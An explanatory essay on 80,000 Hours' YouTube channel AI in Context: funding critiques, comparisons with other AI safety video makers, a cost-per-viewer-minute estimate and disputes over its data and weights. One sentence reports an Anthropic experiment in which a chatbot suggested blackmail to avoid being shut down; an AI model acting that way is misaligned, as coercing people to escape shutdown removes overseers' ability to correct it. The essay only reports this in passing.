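Part of the charge does apply to AI in Context, since Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the largest donor to 80,000 Hours. But Sacks's conclusion doesn't follow, because Chinese and American attitudes could differ for many reasons. And if this money had created Americans' distrust, we would expect them to worry most about extinction. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below jobs and relationships,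 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026.

The same article describes how AI safety groups pay independent creators. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their content dealt with AI's effects on society. The other side has funding too, including from political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump, and Sacks has started a political group of his own.

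Some critics on the left suspect the opposite of what Sacks does. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), an essay on fromjason.xyz, attacks Green's interview with Nate Soares and the SciShow episode that ControlAI paid for. It argues that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and helps large AI companies get licensing rules that would shut out open-source competitors. It also faults Green for leaving out the word "extinction" when he read out a well-known statement on AI risk. That criticism doesn't apply to the AI 2027 video, in which Floyd says near the start that the scenario predicts the extinction of the human race.

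Kokotajlo denied that AI safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but told the Inquirer's reporter that many of them risk being "too cozy" with those companies. The academic who criticized the job board had a similar worry.

Unlike the paid campaigns, AI in Context's videos are made by 80,000 Hours employees, so no outside creator is lending the channel an independent reputation. But Floyd never mentions 80,000 Hours or its donors in his narration of the AI 2027 video. When he tells viewers "we would love to help" them find a role, he doesn't say who "we" are.

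## How it compares with Robert Miles, Rational Animations and others

Several people were already making videos about AI risk when AI in Context launched, with widely different styles and budgets. In September 2025, two people in AI safety funding tried to work out which channels achieve the most per dollar.

### Styles

Robert Miles has made videos about AI safety for about ten years. He mostly talks to the camera about technical arguments, on his own channel and as a guest on Computerphile, a computer science channel. Rational Animations has a team that animates stories and explainers. Drew Spartz used to cover AI industry news on the channel Species, but now makes narrative videos, including some about how superhuman AI could take over the world. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes him as saying that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". AI in Context also tells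 stories, but films them on a set with a presenter and props.

Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts, documentaries and TikTok clips about AI as The Inside View, compares two of these channels' videos on AI 2027 in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025). He recalls that the animated timeline and music in Spartz's video made him feel the scenario, while the board game in AI in Context's video made it more concrete. He already knew the scenario from a podcast and the original text, so newcomers might react differently.

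The makers also help each other. Messinger and Floyd have both appeared on Computerphile, and Messinger had a part in one of Miles's videos, according to 80,000 Hours. She has thanked Spartz for his advice.

A view count may reveal little about a video's style. Spartz got a hit by changing "blackmail" to "murder" in the title of a video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The new title was based on a detail deep in the company's research paper. AI in Context also owes some of its views to changes like this. According to *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, the channel probably made at least two of its three winning thumbnails after launch.

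### An estimate of value per dollar

The September 2025 estimate comes from *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* by Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants through the funding platform Manifund, and Austin Chen, who works there. They wanted to compare AI safety work openly by what it achieves per dollar, as GiveWell does with global health charities. They had some stake in the answer. In Manifund's edition of the post, Chen says AI safety videos were among the platform's most popular projects.

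Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute, or QAVM:

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give the total minutes people spent watching. The other three are the evaluator's judgments:

- **Audience quality** is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population. It rises if viewers are influential, wealthy, very intelligent or at a turning point in their careers. Most values should fall between 1 and 10, though an audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
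- **Fidelity** covers how well the message comes across and how important it is. Miles's average video scores 1. If you would give up two minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores 0.5.
- **Alignment** runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. Someone who most wants people to move into AI safety careers, and cares half as much about pausing AI, would give a video about a pause 0.5. A video urging companies to build AI as fast as possible would get −1.

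Fidelity and alignment overlap, because evaluators usually think a message is important if they agree with it. The formula may therefore count the same opinion twice.

Abramovitch collected view counts and video lengths with a script and assumed that people watched 33% of each video, unless the creator sent better data, as Floyd did. Abramovitch also counted unpaid work at a market salary and subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from each channel's costs.

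He found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 QAVMs per dollar. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about ten minutes of viewing per dollar, and promoting an existing video on YouTube would buy about eight. A Super Bowl advertisement would produce about 24 QAVMs per dollar, adjusted for its mostly American audience.

Species and Cognitive Revolution, a podcast with large sponsorship income, were among the top performers. Rational Animations came eighth. Chen thought AI in Context had undermined the idea that many cheap videos would be the best value for money. The channel still scored well after spending over $100,000 on one video, when others spent $10,000 to $20,000.

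In the comments, Michael Dickens re-ranked the ten channels by views per dollar, and then by a score combining views and viewing time per dollar. A channel average on both would score 1. Neither ranking uses the quality weights.

| | Estimated cost before revenue | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | $126,000 | 36 | 1.55 |
| Species | $200,000 | 35 | 1.52 |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | 7 | 0.21 |
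| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | 5 | 0.16 |

AI in Context had the highest combined score of all ten channels. The quality weights favored Miles, who got 12 for audience quality, while Rational Animations got 4. AI in Context and Species each got about 0.5 for fidelity.

### One hit against ten years of videos

According to Messinger's later figures, people had watched the AI 2027 video for 1.4 million hours, or 84 million minutes, by December 2025. It cost about $160,000, so each dollar bought about 525 minutes. Abramovitch's estimate for Miles was 31.6 million minutes for $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar. Without the weights, the AI 2027 video was therefore about sixteen times as cost-effective. Weighting for audience and fidelity raises Miles's figure to about 380. AI in Context would still be ahead with an audience weight of 2, the lowest Abramovitch says he gave any channel,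 as long as its alignment score was above about 0.7.

But Miles disputed the figures. His channel's own data showed 46.4 million minutes of viewing, and he estimated that his Computerphile videos added another 97 million. He also thought he had received only about $300,000 in total, a figure he got from an AI research tool. Those numbers work out to about 480 minutes per dollar, nearly as many as the AI 2027 video, and applying his audience weight would put him far ahead.

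That correction is too generous to Miles. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles had given up while funding himself, at $100,000 a year for ten years. AI in Context's costs include staff time, so leaving out Miles's would be unfair. The cost of running Computerphile is also missing. But some of Miles's grant money paid for projects other than videos. If we keep the $1 million and include Computerphile, he gets about 144 minutes per dollar. Miles's result can therefore range from 32 to 480, depending on choices reasonable people could disagree about.

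A deeper problem with the comparison is that Miles's average includes his early work and his least popular videos, while AI in Context had released only one long video when Abramovitch and Chen made their estimate. Messinger agreed that it would be hard to predict the channel's future from one hit. The MechaHitler video then produced about 144 minutes per dollar, which brought the average for the two videos down to about 327. That is still a very good result, but a funder who expected in September 2025 that every video would match the first would have been badly wrong.

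Old videos also keep attracting viewers at almost no extra cost, which favors Miles in the comparison. The host of the channel Doom Debates complained that the method penalizes new channels, because they invest heavily before their audiences grow. The list excludes channels that failed and closed, so the ten on it make AI safety video look like a safer investment than it is.

The cost of the AI 2027 video is also uncertain. Floyd told Abramovitch that 80,000 Hours had spent $50,750 directly and $75,200 on staff time, or about $126,000 in total. Messinger later gave about $160,000. The direct costs match, so the difference must come from how the two valued staff time. Messinger counted about 450 hours and says her total depends on some assumptions. Over those hours, her staff costs work out to about $244 an hour and Floyd's to about $167. With Floyd's total, the video produced about 667 minutes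 per dollar instead of 525. Neither total seems to include the cost of building the newsletter list that helped launch the video.

The main issue with Rational Animations is how much it spends. Abramovitch first estimated its funding from public grants, but the channel told him it had received $4,395,132. He said it spent more than all the other channels combined. Another commenter, Nick Laing, loves Rational Animations and shows its videos to friends, but was "gobsmacked" by the total. He estimated that each of its videos cost about $100,000, and said he would rather fund 80,000 Hours if its later videos were even a tenth as good as its first. Measured by watch hours, the MechaHitler video was well above that threshold, with 30% of the first video's total.

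### Disputes about the data and the weights

Trazzi found several errors in the data. He said that Abramovitch had underestimated the viewing time of his TikTok clips by a factor of ten and had counted his costs as $24,000 when they were $8,000. With his numbers, he got 389 QAVMs per dollar instead of 18. He also pointed out that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for the institute's whole channel, and that the podcast had only about one million. He thought 33% was far too high an estimate of how much of a podcast people watch, since they watched an average of 12% of his own most popular ones.

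Abramovitch accepted that the institute's figures covered the whole channel and invited corrections, but denied making data errors. Trazzi had been posting clips for about thirteen weeks, some of them before his grant, and Abramovitch thought the unpaid weeks should count as a cost. Otherwise, creators could look more cost-effective just by not paying themselves. I think he is right about the costs, but this doesn't answer the complaint about viewing time. These errors don't directly affect the figure for AI in Context, because Floyd had supplied the watch data, but they make its comparison with other channels less certain.

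The argument about audience quality started with an informal survey. Abramovitch asked about fifty people which AI safety creators they watched or liked best. All of them named Miles first, and three said they work in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch introduced the audience weight partly because of answers like these.

Trazzi thought Miles's weight shouldn't be three times that of Rational Animations, because Miles was the first AI safety YouTuber and shows his face, so people who work in the field will naturally think of him. Abramovitch replied that the survey result was so striking that Miles's weight should probably be higher. He also argued that Miles attracts a technical audience, and that 12 is less extreme than it sounds, since the average American's share of GDP is about seven times the world average.

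The three careers are the best evidence in the exercise that anyone's videos have changed what people do. But we can't learn much from the survey about how Miles compares with AI in Context. People who discovered the subject through the AI 2027 video had had only two months to change careers, while Miles's viewers could have had years. The survey also missed everyone who watched his videos and didn't get involved.

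Abramovitch pointed out that Rational Animations came eighth even without the quality weights, because of its high costs. This explains the rank that surprised Trazzi, but it doesn't settle how the channel compares with Miles. The two had similar results per dollar before the weights were applied, and the weights created most of the gap.

Trazzi's ratings of his own work show how unstable such weights are. Abramovitch had given Trazzi's TikTok clips an overall quality of 0.1. Trazzi first rated them 2, then halved that to 1 after Neel Nanda, another commenter, doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take in much of what they see. The revised rating is still ten times Abramovitch's, a larger gap than the one between many of the channels.

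Other commenters questioned whether minutes are the right measure. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch an hour-long video, even though the longer video would produce more viewing time. Dickens also suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. Abramovitch thought the value of extra minutes falls only slightly, and asked when anyone had last taken action because of a video under a minute long. Messinger added that very short videos wouldn't do well on YouTube, and that a longer story doesn't necessarily take more effort to make. AI in Context does well by either measure, since only Trazzi's TikTok clips got more views per dollar.

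### Was it the topic?

The success of the AI 2027 video may have had more to do with the scenario it covered than with AI in Context. The BBC and Mithuna Yoganathan also had unusual success with the scenario, without Floyd or his team.

Mithuna's eightfold success is an especially useful comparison because she already had an established average. AI in Context had none when it launched, but its later videos provide a rough baseline. The AI 2027 video got 3.3 times as many views as the MechaHitler video by December 2025, and about ten times as many as the If Anyone Builds It video had in its first two months. An eightfold boost from the topic falls within that range. The comparison is crude because the later videos had less time to gain views but could start with the subscribers the first one had attracted.

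So the topic could explain most of the difference between the first video and the later ones. It can't explain the success of the MechaHitler video, though that video also had a well-known subject. Species has had a hit of a similar size in a different style, so filmed documentaries aren't the only way to reach a large audience.

### What an hour of viewing achieves

One forum commenter compared QAVMs to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents, since viewing matters only if it leads to something else. Trazzi proposed replacing viewer minutes with views multiplied by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. His main example was a video that the YouTube channel Siliconversations made with a campaign group, asking viewers to email their representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email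 for every 40 views. Rational Animations made a video with the same group that got 1.4 million views but, according to people Trazzi spoke to at both organizations, far fewer emails.

Trazzi thinks the Siliconversations video worked because the whole video was about sending the email. AI in Context asks for action only at the end of a long story and offers many links. It might do badly by Trazzi's measure, and he suggested that 80,000 Hours check whether traffic to the linked sites had risen. But he warned that counting immediate actions could be short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

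Changes of mind can be measured more directly. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about these risks, said that it surveys people before and after they see its media work, and that on average 22% lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. A Berkeley student proposed on Manifund to test the QAVM weights with eight watch parties of ten people each, plus raters and experts, for $14,800. Mox, a venue connected with Manifund, used an estimate of 120 viewer minutes per dollar to promote a fellowship for twenty video creators. That estimate measures the cost of getting attention, but not what the attention achieves.

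Messinger, of 80,000 Hours, thinks an hour of watching is worth roughly 1/3 to 1/300 of an hour spent reading the organization's website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people 80,000 Hours most wants to reach, and they probably engage less deeply. But they are also less likely to have found the organization without the video.

This range is wide enough to support opposite conclusions. If an hour of watching is worth 1/3 of an hour of reading, the AI 2027 video's 1.4 million hours are worth about 467,000 hours of reading, nearly three times what the whole website received in 2024. At 1/300, they are worth about 4,700 hours, or 3% of the website's total. Messinger puts the video's cost at 11 cents per hour watched, which is 33 cents per equivalent hour of reading at 1/3 and $33 at 1/300. The MechaHitler video cost 39 cents per hour watched, or $1.17 and $117 per equivalent hour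 of reading.

Messinger says that even 1/300 would put the cost toward the lower end for programs 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile, but she doesn't give the other programs' costs. In 2024, the organization spent about $18 for every hour people engaged with its content. The comparison is rough because that spending also covered career advice and the job board, but it suggests the videos wouldn't be clearly cheap if the lowest value is right.

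In January 2026, Messinger conceded that the team still didn't know how much impact it was having. 80,000 Hours had surveyed 91 organizations about its job board and learned of around 181 new placements, but its half-year update gave no comparable result for the videos. As of late October 2026, Messinger had not announced a measure of what the videos achieve in any comments on the Effective Altruism Forum.
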